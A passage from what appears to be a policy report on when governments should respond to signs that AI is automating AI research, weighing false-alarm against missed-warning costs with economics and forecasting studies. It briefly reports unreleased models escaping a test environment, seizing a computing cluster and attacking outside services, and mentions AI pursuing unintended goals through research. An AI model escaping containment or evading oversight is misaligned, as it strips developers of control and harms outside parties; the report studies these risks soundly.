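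*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45%, or about $5.2 billion, from the previous quarter. If all of that growth depended on better models, an 18-day delay would postpone about a fifth of it, or $1 billion, and a hold on every leading company would postpone perhaps twice as much. Users lose more than this if new models are worth more to them than they pay. If the next generation would be worth $500 billion a year, an 18-day delay would lose about $25 billion of that value.

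A company could recover part of this loss by moving staff and computing power to other work. The Institute for Progress suggests moving them to new products or to research that would make further automation safer.

How much of its lead a company loses depends on which companies the hold covers. If it covers every leading American company, none falls behind another, but a foreign company six months behind would close about a tenth of the gap during an 18-day delay. A national security official could reasonably judge this loss to be much greater than the revenue figures indicate, especially if holds recurred several times a year.

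### Costs that outlast the response

People will remember a restriction after the government lifts it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Developers and their customers worried about the government's willingness to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reports a 3.7% fall in a contract that tracked the company's expected share price. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that would be $37 billion, a hundred times the lost sales. The fall suggests that the precedent could cost more than the interruption, but the price of one speculative contract is weak evidence, and FutureSearch's central valuation did not fall.

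Rules can also stay in place after the reason for them is gone. Trump's executive order of early June 2026 had set up a voluntary framework for testing models and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the directive imposed the advance approval that the order had disclaimed. The progressive Center for American Progress likewise describes an emerging licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic's new filter also remained after the order ended, and it flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

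When think tanks on the left and the right both object to a measure, few people may defend the next one. But failing to warn also carries a political risk. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harm comes first, public pressure could produce badly designed rules, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. Part of the damage from backlash therefore belongs in M, the loss from a missed warning.

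Large companies may even benefit from a false alarm. A $2 million compliance bill is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue but serious for a 20-person startup. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. A government can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does. Early escalation does not always favor incumbents, since the June order hurt Anthropic, but Anthropic had not asked for that order.

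### The case against acting early

Sacks has also questioned whether there is much to warn about. In August 2025 he argued that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering around similar performance. If he is right, competition already limits the danger, and a government that slows its own companies gives up a lead without gaining anything. But similar performance is weak evidence that progress is slow, since several companies could accelerate together and stay close.

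In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. Governments would then have time to see harms develop and respond to them. They also argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could make ordinary risks worse. In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure, while wide access helps defenders find weaknesses. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

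If they are right, F includes increased danger as well as lost money, and the cautious response may not be the safe one. The June order is some evidence for this, since it took Mythos away from people who were using it to defend computer systems.

Automated research is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow adoption gives people time to react, because an AI company can adopt its own model immediately, without waiting for hospitals, courts or other businesses to change how they work. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited and that turning capability into large-scale power would still take time. The disagreement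 is about whether automated research could cause irreversible harm before anyone has a chance to react.

The critics argue mostly against burdensome responses. They regard reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right and support transparency and reporting that would help governments learn how AI is developing. A data request serves that purpose, and it meets the Institute for Progress's condition that early policies should impose little burden even if the danger proves unlikely. The critics' case is much stronger against a 90-day hold, especially one based on a single noisy reading.

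### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

The evidence is mixed for this "cry wolf" effect, which Roulston and Smith built into their model of weather warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used a statistical model of casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The study drew on real tornadoes and deaths, a considerable strength. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that the model missed.

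In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A decision aid recommended when to salt, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Many false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both compliance and decisions. The penalties were only part of a game, so the size of the effect may differ in real emergencies.

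Other studies found little effect. *Crying Wolf* (Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and concluded that earlier false alarms had not strongly influenced whether people evacuated. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. These surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behavior, and people may report acting more responsibly than they do when a warning comes.

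None of this research covers AI companies or legislators. They get far fewer warnings than people in tornado-prone areas and can read the evidence behind each one, but they have commercial or political reasons to dismiss it. A reasonable approach is to include a modest loss of credibility in F and see how much it matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to heed the next warning, and that there is a 20% chance the next warning is about a real danger. The expected loss is then 1% of M. At a loss ratio of 20, F is 5% of M, so including the lost credibility raises it to 6%, and the threshold in the running example rises from 1.24 to 1.27. If the drop were 25 points, F would double to 10% of M and the threshold would rise to 1.35.

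The loss of trust in later warnings could do much more harm than the direct burden of a data request. Officials can avoid most of that harm by treating the request as routine and not announcing an emergency. They could also include a probability in any public warning, which helped participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's study.

### When a correct alarm looks false

A successful response can remove the evidence that it was necessary. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about how much of the work was needed. If nothing goes wrong after a hold on automated research, people may not be able to tell whether the acceleration was never dangerous or the hold gave them time to make it safe.

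When officials respond to an alarm and no harm follows, they learn little about whether the alarm was correct. In the running example, with a loss ratio of 20 and a prior of 0.2, an alarm has a 47% chance of being correct. Suppose that harm is certain in the fast state without a response, and that the response prevents it nine times out of ten. If no harm follows the response, the chance that the alarm was correct falls only to 45%. If officials had not responded, the absence of harm would have meant that the state was steady.

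Critics who count every uneventful alarm as false will overestimate the false-alarm rate, while officials can defend any mistake by saying that their response worked. To avoid both errors, a government should decide beforehand what evidence would show whether an alarm was false. During a hold, for example, a company could run small supervised experiments to measure how much the new model speeds up research. A speedup near zero would suggest a false alarm, even if the hold had gone smoothly.

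### A range for each response

The ranges below are illustrative. They cover direct costs and leave out damage to credibility and the effects of precedent, which nobody has measured well.

| Response | Main sources of loss | F (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Data request to five companies | Staff time | $0.3 million to $3 million |
| Outside audits of the same companies | Auditors, staff time, risk of leaks | $3 million to $30 million |
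| Three-week restriction on one leading model | Lost sales, lost productivity | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 90-day hold on research use at all leading companies | Later models, delayed benefits, lead lost to foreign rivals | $1 billion to $30 billion |

In the running example, going from a $1 million data request to a $5 billion hold would raise the threshold by 1.36 if M stayed the same, which is more than the distance between the average readings in the steady and fast states. In practice M would change too, because a data request prevents much less harm than a hold. The cost of the hold is also uncertain, and moving from the bottom of its range to the top raises the threshold by 0.54.

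## What a missed warning costs

### Avoidable loss

A hold that costs billions of dollars is worthwhile only if it prevents something worse. The loss from a missed warning, M, is therefore the avoidable loss, meaning the harm that a timely response would have prevented in the fast state, minus what the response would have cost there:

M = (a − b) × H − C

Here *a* is the chance of a disaster in the fast state without a response, *b* is the chance with a timely response, *H* is the harm from the disaster, and *C* is the cost of the response in the fast state.

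Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 90-day hold lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, roughly a tenth of a year's world output, from 5% to 4%. That prevents an expected $100 billion of harm. The hold delays the next model by 18 days in the steady state and 45 days in the fast state, so if it costs $5 billion in the steady state, it costs about $12.5 billion in the fast state. Subtracting $12.5 billion from the harm prevented gives an M of $87.5 billion, and dividing M by the $5 billion steady-state cost gives a loss ratio of 17.5.

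If the hold would have made no difference, a equals b, and missing the warning does no harm and even saves the $12.5 billion. A terrible outcome therefore justifies a sensitive trigger only if someone can prevent or lessen it.

### What early notice buys

Early notice gives people time to build defenses, such as repairing vulnerable software or preparing for an engineered pandemic. Much of this work takes a fixed number of months, however fast AI improves. If repairs take six months and AI is progressing at four times its old rate, attackers gain what used to be two years of AI improvement before the repairs are finished. Outsiders may also not know what to prepare for. Toner and colleagues point out that faster research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release.

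A warning also helps people keep control of the research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise. If AI systems run ten times as many experiments and the number of reviewers stays the same, people who used to check every experiment can check only one in ten. In the worst case that Toner and colleagues describe, an AI system could use the research process to pursue goals its developers never intended.

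The third loss is the chance to negotiate. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict. Rivals have more reason to accept limits while neither knows who will win. An agreement also needs ways to check compliance, which GovAI wants governments to develop in advance.

### The argument that acceleration compounds

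How much a missed warning costs depends heavily on whether the acceleration feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for this that people could measure. It concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

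- the return to research, meaning how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort;
- the extra research effort that a more capable model provides;
- the extra capability that better efficiency provides.

They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep up the pace, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

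Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point since early 2025. Over 4.5 points, effort would rise by about half instead of doubling, and the loop would slow down.

Human research alone has not met the condition either. Cunningham and colleagues cite, among others, a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of past returns to software research. It found that progress did not sustain its own acceleration without an additional feedback loop, which AI systems that do research could supply.

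The 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff now estimate their speedup at about twelvefold. If the rise from fourfold to twelvefold took less than about seven points on the index, the loop would be above the threshold by the same rough method.

Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, works backwards from her colleagues' estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Better software is only one source of progress, and AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips, so software must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power hasn't sped up, researchers' work must have sped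 up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Linch (2026) suggests in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a twofold speedup could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. For illustration, if the speedup is twofold for six months and then doubles every six months, two years would bring 15 years of progress at the old rate, compared with four years if it stayed twofold. A six-month delay in responding would allow one year of that progress at the start of the two years and eight years of it at the end.

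Even steady progress at the new rate leaves little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several simple extrapolations, most of which left out further speedup from automation. The results put the arrival of AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff between July 2027 and mid-2028. But three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer, so their new forecasts also call for caution.

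### What could stop it

The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor can replace computing power, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They used data on how four AI companies changed their mix of the two as wages and chip prices changed from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labor can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is near 0, extra labor achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

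The basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. When the researchers assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0 and nearly rules an explosion out. They had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

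Cotra's estimate falls between these results because her model uses an elasticity of 1. If the true value were near 0, even a thousandfold increase in research labor could not double progress. An observed doubling caused mainly by AI labor would therefore be strong evidence against a bottleneck that severe. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check either point properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

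Progress could also stall because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the other would need as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A shortage of good training data could have a similar effect, and some algorithmic improvements may only help in larger training runs, which need more chips.

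Skill at AI research may not carry over to other fields either. An AI system could become excellent at optimizing code, where it can check its results quickly, but remain poor at running a factory or developing a drug. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected broad abilities to follow almost automatically, while others thought each new field would need costly data and slow trial and error. If the second group is right, the automation of research would affect the world only after a delay, which governments could use to respond.

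The workshop's participants also disagreed about what will happen to human researchers. Researchers might become unnecessary or remain the bottleneck, or progress might keep requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In the last case, research could move very fast with people still central to it, which would preserve some of the oversight that a missed warning otherwise puts at risk.

Researchers still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, though the disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

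### How each view changes M

The same $10 trillion disaster gives very different values of M under these views. Someone who expects an explosion, and thinks 90 days of preparation would help a lot, might estimate that the hold lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which makes M nearly $1 trillion. Someone who expects a bottleneck to limit the danger might estimate 0.1 percentage points. The hold would then prevent $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $12.5 billion, so M would be slightly negative.

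A person who expects an unstoppable explosion also gets a negative M. Extreme pessimists and extreme optimists therefore both have reason to oppose the hold. M is highest for people who think the danger is large and the response works.

If automated research affects the world only after a delay, a government that misses the early warning may get a second chance to act. Suppose the hold lowers the chance of disaster by 1 point, but a later response could achieve half of that reduction. The early warning then accounts for only 0.5 points, and M falls from $87.5 billion to $37.5 billion (ignoring the cost of the later response).

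An analyst who expects a growth spurt can treat it as part of the steady state, which lowers the prior probability of the fast state, or as a mild version of the fast state, which lowers M. Doing both would count the same doubt twice and make the trigger too insensitive.

### When a choice closes off other choices

Some losses are worse than their size suggests because nobody can undo them. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how irreversibility changes a decision when people expect to learn more later. A government that leaves a forest standing can still build there if the forest turns out to have little value, but if it builds first, it can't get the forest back after learning that it was valuable. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, because it lets the government use what it learns.

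In an illustrative two-period example of automated research, there is a 20% chance of the fast state. A hold costs $10 billion per period. Letting research continue in the fast state, in either period, causes $70 billion of irreversible harm.

Suppose first that the government will learn nothing between the periods. Holding research in both periods costs $20 billion. Letting it continue has an expected loss of $14 billion (20% of $70 billion), so it is the better choice.

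Now suppose the government will know the true state before the second period. It can hold in the first period for $10 billion, then continue the hold only if the state is fast, which adds an average of $2 billion. The average total is $12 billion, so holding is now better. Learning the state helps only if the government held at the start, because otherwise the harm would already have happened by the second period.

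| Illustrative case | Cost of a false alarm, F | Cost of a missed warning, M | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm, nothing learned | $20 billion | $50 billion | 29% |
| Irreversible harm, state known before period two | $10 billion | $50 billion | 17% |
| Harm repairable for $15 billion, state known before period two | $10 billion | $5 billion | 67% |

Learning lowers F, because a government that discovers its mistake can lift the hold early. Irreversibility raises M. In the last row, a government that misses the warning pays $15 billion for repairs and $10 billion for a hold in the second period, which is only $5 billion more than it would have paid to hold throughout. F and M already include the option value here, so adding a premium for irreversibility would count that value twice.

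The argument fails if the hold prevents the learning. A company that shuts down its new model completely may know no more after 90 days than it did before, in which case the first row applies. This is another reason to allow small supervised experiments during a hold.

### When the response can't be undone either

A hold may also close off choices. Whitfill and Wu quote Amodei's argument that a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage because AI systems can help build smarter ones. If he is right, a country that pauses while a rival continues might never catch up. The compounding that makes a missed warning so harmful would also make a badly designed response harmful, and C in the formula for M would have to include the lost lead.

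In the two-period example, a small risk of permanent loss can remove the advantage of holding first. If the hold carries a 10% chance of a permanent loss worth $20 billion, its expected cost rises by $2 billion to $14 billion, equal to the cost of letting research continue. The same calculation applies to a temporary rule that a government might never repeal.

The objection applies mainly when rivals are free to continue. If they can steal the work, racing may not protect the lead anyway. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. A government can set an end date for a hold, but not for an AI system's escape from human control. This supports a short hold more than an open-ended ban.

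### Economists' attempts to price the stakes

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) estimates how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth from AI. His simple model assumes a 1% chance each year that AI kills everyone, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. In this model, people who value each doubling of consumption equally would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

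Growth of 10% a year adds about 0.1 units of well-being annually on this scale, while a 1% risk each year means an expected loss of 1% of all the well-being people would lose by dying. The gain exceeds the expected loss until well-being reaches 10 units. If well-being starts at 6, it reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen about 50-fold and the accumulated risk is 33%.

The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If well-being approaches a ceiling, as in Jones's models with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds very little, and people will accept only a small risk, around 2% or less. At a coefficient of 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the well-being that unlimited wealth could add.

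*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion, assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with consumption, society should never develop the technology. If nobody could stop AI development, even a 1% risk would justify spending at least 10% of consumption every year, or several trillion dollars worldwide, to remove it.

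These models are mostly about whether to develop AI at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) is closer to the problem of setting a trigger, because it assumes that society learns about the danger over time. In the model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster whose damage is partly irreversible. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly.

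These models estimate the cost of the disaster or the value of removing the risk completely. None of them gives M directly, because M depends on how much of the risk a particular response removes.

### A range for M

The table applies the formula for M to the 90-day hold, again assuming a disaster that costs $10 trillion, an F of $5 billion and a prior of 0.2. The thresholds are values of the acceleration factor in the running example.

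| Reduction in the chance of disaster (illustrative) | M | Loss ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | −$2.5 billion | None | Never hold |
| 0.5 percentage points | $37.5 billion | 7.5 | 1.40 |
| 1 percentage point | $87.5 billion | 17.5 | 1.26 |
| 10 percentage points | $987.5 billion | 198 | 0.88 |

A reasonable range for M is therefore zero to about $1 trillion, with a middle value near $90 billion. That middle value gives a loss ratio close to the 20 in the running example, but a different hold cost could easily change the ratio. If F were $1 billion, the ratio for a 1-point reduction would be 98. If F were $30 billion, the hold would cost $75 billion in the fast state, and the ratio would fall to 0.8.

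Including extinction would raise the top of the range much further. If each life is valued at $1 million, far less than rich countries use in their safety rules, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A hold that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would then be worth $800 billion.

M depends most on the assumption about how much the response lowers the chance of disaster. A larger disaster increases the benefit of a hold only if the hold lowers that chance. This assumption also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has tried a 90-day hold, and the effect would depend on what companies and governments did with the 90 days.

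## How often the indicator will be wrong

The error rates in the running example assume that readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.4. An official setting a real trigger would need evidence for that number. Economists who try to predict financial crises get such evidence by checking indicators against past crises, but their results give reason for caution about this method.

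### Learning from past financial crises

Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching a range of economic statistics and raising an alarm whenever one of them crosses its threshold. An alarm counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Edison (2000) reports in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that their data covered 20 countries and 72 currency crises between 1970 and 1995. Banking crises are rarer, making up only 26 of the 102 financial crises studied by Kaminsky (2000), and Edison notes that the method predicted them less well.

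Reinhart and her coauthors set each threshold to minimize the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months with an alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. This is the inverse of an alarm's likelihood ratio. Berg and Pattillo (1999) repeated the work in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* and found that the best indicator was the real exchange rate, which shows how expensive a country's goods have become for foreigners. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.25, so its alarms were four times as common before a crisis as in calm months.

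This ratio doesn't account for how bad each of the two errors is, and it favors thresholds that hardly ever fire. In the running example, it falls from 0.28 at a threshold of 1.24 to 0.01 at a threshold of 2.0 and keeps falling, so an official who minimized it would end up with a trigger that never fires. Edison avoided this by searching only among thresholds that flag between 10% and 20% of readings, and most indicators ended up at the 10% limit. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate had the best ratio but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signaled at all.

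### Testing on crises the model had not seen

A model can fit past crises by luck, especially if researchers try many statistics on a few crises. Berg and Pattillo therefore tested how well three models published before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian financial crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts.

The third was a version of the early-warning system above, which combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis. Berg and Pattillo tested it on 460 monthly observations, 122 of which fell in the 24 months before a crisis. When the alarm was set to go off at any probability above 50%, the model raised six alarms, five of them correct, and missed the other 117 pre-crisis observations. When the threshold was 25%, it caught 31 of the 122, but 52 of its 83 alarms were false.

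These forecasts were better than guessing. At the lower cutoff, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of periods without an alarm. But an official with a loss ratio of 20 should respond at any probability above 4.8%, and so should have responded whether or not the alarm sounded.

### Weighing the two errors

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, put the policymaker's preferences into the calculation. They predicted booms in share and property prices that led to a serious slowdown, partly because there are too few banking crises to study. They tested 89 indicators in 18 rich countries, over a period with 24 costly booms, and scored each one by this loss:

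loss = θ × (share of missed warnings) + (1 − θ) × (share of false alarms)

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, is the policymaker's relative aversion to missing a boom. It has to reflect both how common booms are and how harmful each error is. In the terms used so far, θ equals pM / (pM + (1 − p)F), which comes to 0.83 in the running example, where the prior is 0.2 and the loss ratio is 20.

| Weight on missed booms (θ) | Best indicator, measured against its trend | Pre-boom quarters flagged | False alarms in other quarters | Approximate reduction in loss |
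|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.5 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.8 | National GDP | 99% | 63% | 33% |

The last column compares each indicator with the better of two simple policies, never responding and always responding. Indicators helped most when the policymaker cared about both errors equally. When the policymaker cared much more about one error than the other, ignoring the indicator was nearly as good as using it.

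The official in the running example is closest to the last row, where the best of 89 real indicators reduced the loss by a third. The example's invented indicator reduces it by 59%, which is optimistic by the standards of finance. Its standard deviation would have to be 0.72 instead of 0.4 to match the 82% and 32% in the middle row.

Even these results overstate how well the indicators work, because Alessi and Detken chose the cutoffs after seeing all the booms. The published version has a more modest title, *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011). Alessi and Detken also looked at the 11 quarters before the financial turmoil of 2007. Global private credit gave a warning in seven of those quarters under one way of calculating past trends and in none under another, while the global money supply gave no warning.

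Alessi and Detken suspected that central bankers preferred missing a boom to acting on a false alarm. A central bank can cut interest rates after missing a boom, but it will face public anger if it ends a harmless one. A government may have no comparable remedy for an irreversible acceleration in AI.

### No past case to learn from

To calculate both error rates, an analyst needs readings from the steady state and from the fast state. The history of AI supplies at most the first kind, since people disagree about whether progress in 2026 is still steady. An analyst can count a proposed trigger's false alarms by applying it to earlier years, but can't count its missed warnings without a past runaway acceleration.

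Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty with large biological attacks. They concluded that experts can give careful estimates but that nobody can check those estimates against attacks that have never happened. For automated research, the available substitutes are staff surveys, trends in test scores and expert forecasts, each of which is wrong in different ways.

### Staff surveys

Asking researchers is the simplest way to find out whether AI is speeding up research, but people can be badly wrong about their own work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

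That trial used early-2025 tools and no longer describes what AI can do. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. These figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and the trial couldn't measure the speedup on those tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

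Anthropic's survey of its own staff had different faults. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR criticized the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both a negligible chance and one of 49%. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company was trying to rule the danger out.

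Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. Even so, a company that questions only the alarming answers is likely to end up with fewer of them. METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

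The developers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them, an error that would cause false alarms if a trigger relied on such estimates. The design of Anthropic's survey made the opposite error, missed warnings, more likely. Because bias can run in either direction, officials can't correct surveys by a standard amount, and a larger sample won't help if all respondents share the same bias. Better questions would help, and METR recommends neutral wording and either an option for a chance below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

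### Trends in test scores

Anterola and colleagues propose a more objective test, which measures progress by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test takes the gain in score between a company's latest leading model and one it released at least three months earlier, and divides it by the time between them. It then divides this rate by a baseline rate, calculated in the same way from an earlier, fixed period, and compares the result with a threshold of five. The baseline period is fixed because, if it kept moving forward, a gradual acceleration would become part of the baseline and might never show up as a break.

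They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two earlier Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. The ratio is 3.29 if Mythos is instead compared with Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before it.

A small error in scores matters more when the gap between two models is shorter. If the gain in score were wrong by two points in either direction, the first result would range from 2.3 to 3.0 and the second from 2.6 to 4.0. Both ranges are below five but above the factor of two in Anthropic's policy, although that policy also depends on what caused the acceleration. Faster progress could come from more computing power rather than automated research, and a trend in scores doesn't show which.

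The fivefold threshold comes from OpenAI's framework, which requires the faster pace to last several months. Anterola and colleagues show that three months at five times the old rate produces one extra year of progress, as does a full year at twice the old rate. But a steady threefold acceleration would trigger only the twofold rule, even though it would produce two extra years of progress in its first year. The fivefold rule's design also makes it slow to trigger, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help.

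Scores are noisy too. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Understanding AI points out that the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons doubled every four months, say, that range would cover about 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, notes that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, even though Sonnet 3.5 was released 15 months later and is clearly better. The trend is visible over several years but not over the few months in which a government might have to act.

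The measurement gets worse as models improve. By May 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, METR's test contained only a few tasks that the leading models couldn't complete. METR reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. A model that completes nearly every task can't score much higher, however much it improves. A test running out of hard tasks will therefore lead to missed warnings just when progress is fastest. The Epoch index can avoid this for longer by adding new tests, but each addition might change the trend.

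### Expert forecasts

Forecasts are the only forward-looking substitute. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely automated research was to cause a sharp acceleration. The groups were small, and the event has no past frequency to compare their answers with. Experts can also make the same mistake as each other, as Lifland and colleagues did when they thought the recent acceleration was very unlikely.

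Forecasts are more useful for choosing the prior probability than as an indicator. An official who uses the experts' estimate as the prior and then treats the same experts' alarm as new evidence counts one opinion twice. Anthropic's threshold makes this error more likely because the company can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling.

Combining several kinds of evidence should help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends it. The paper proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs and how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of staff, and warns that no single measure tracks automation perfectly. Evidence from finance suggests the improvement may be modest, however. When Alessi and Detken required two indicators to cross their thresholds together, the best pair for the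 euro area reduced false alarms from 14% to 9% of calm quarters and still caught 60% of pre-boom quarters, down from 63%. The gain in usefulness was only about two percentage points. Two measures also add little if they share a fault, such as relying on the same company's records.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

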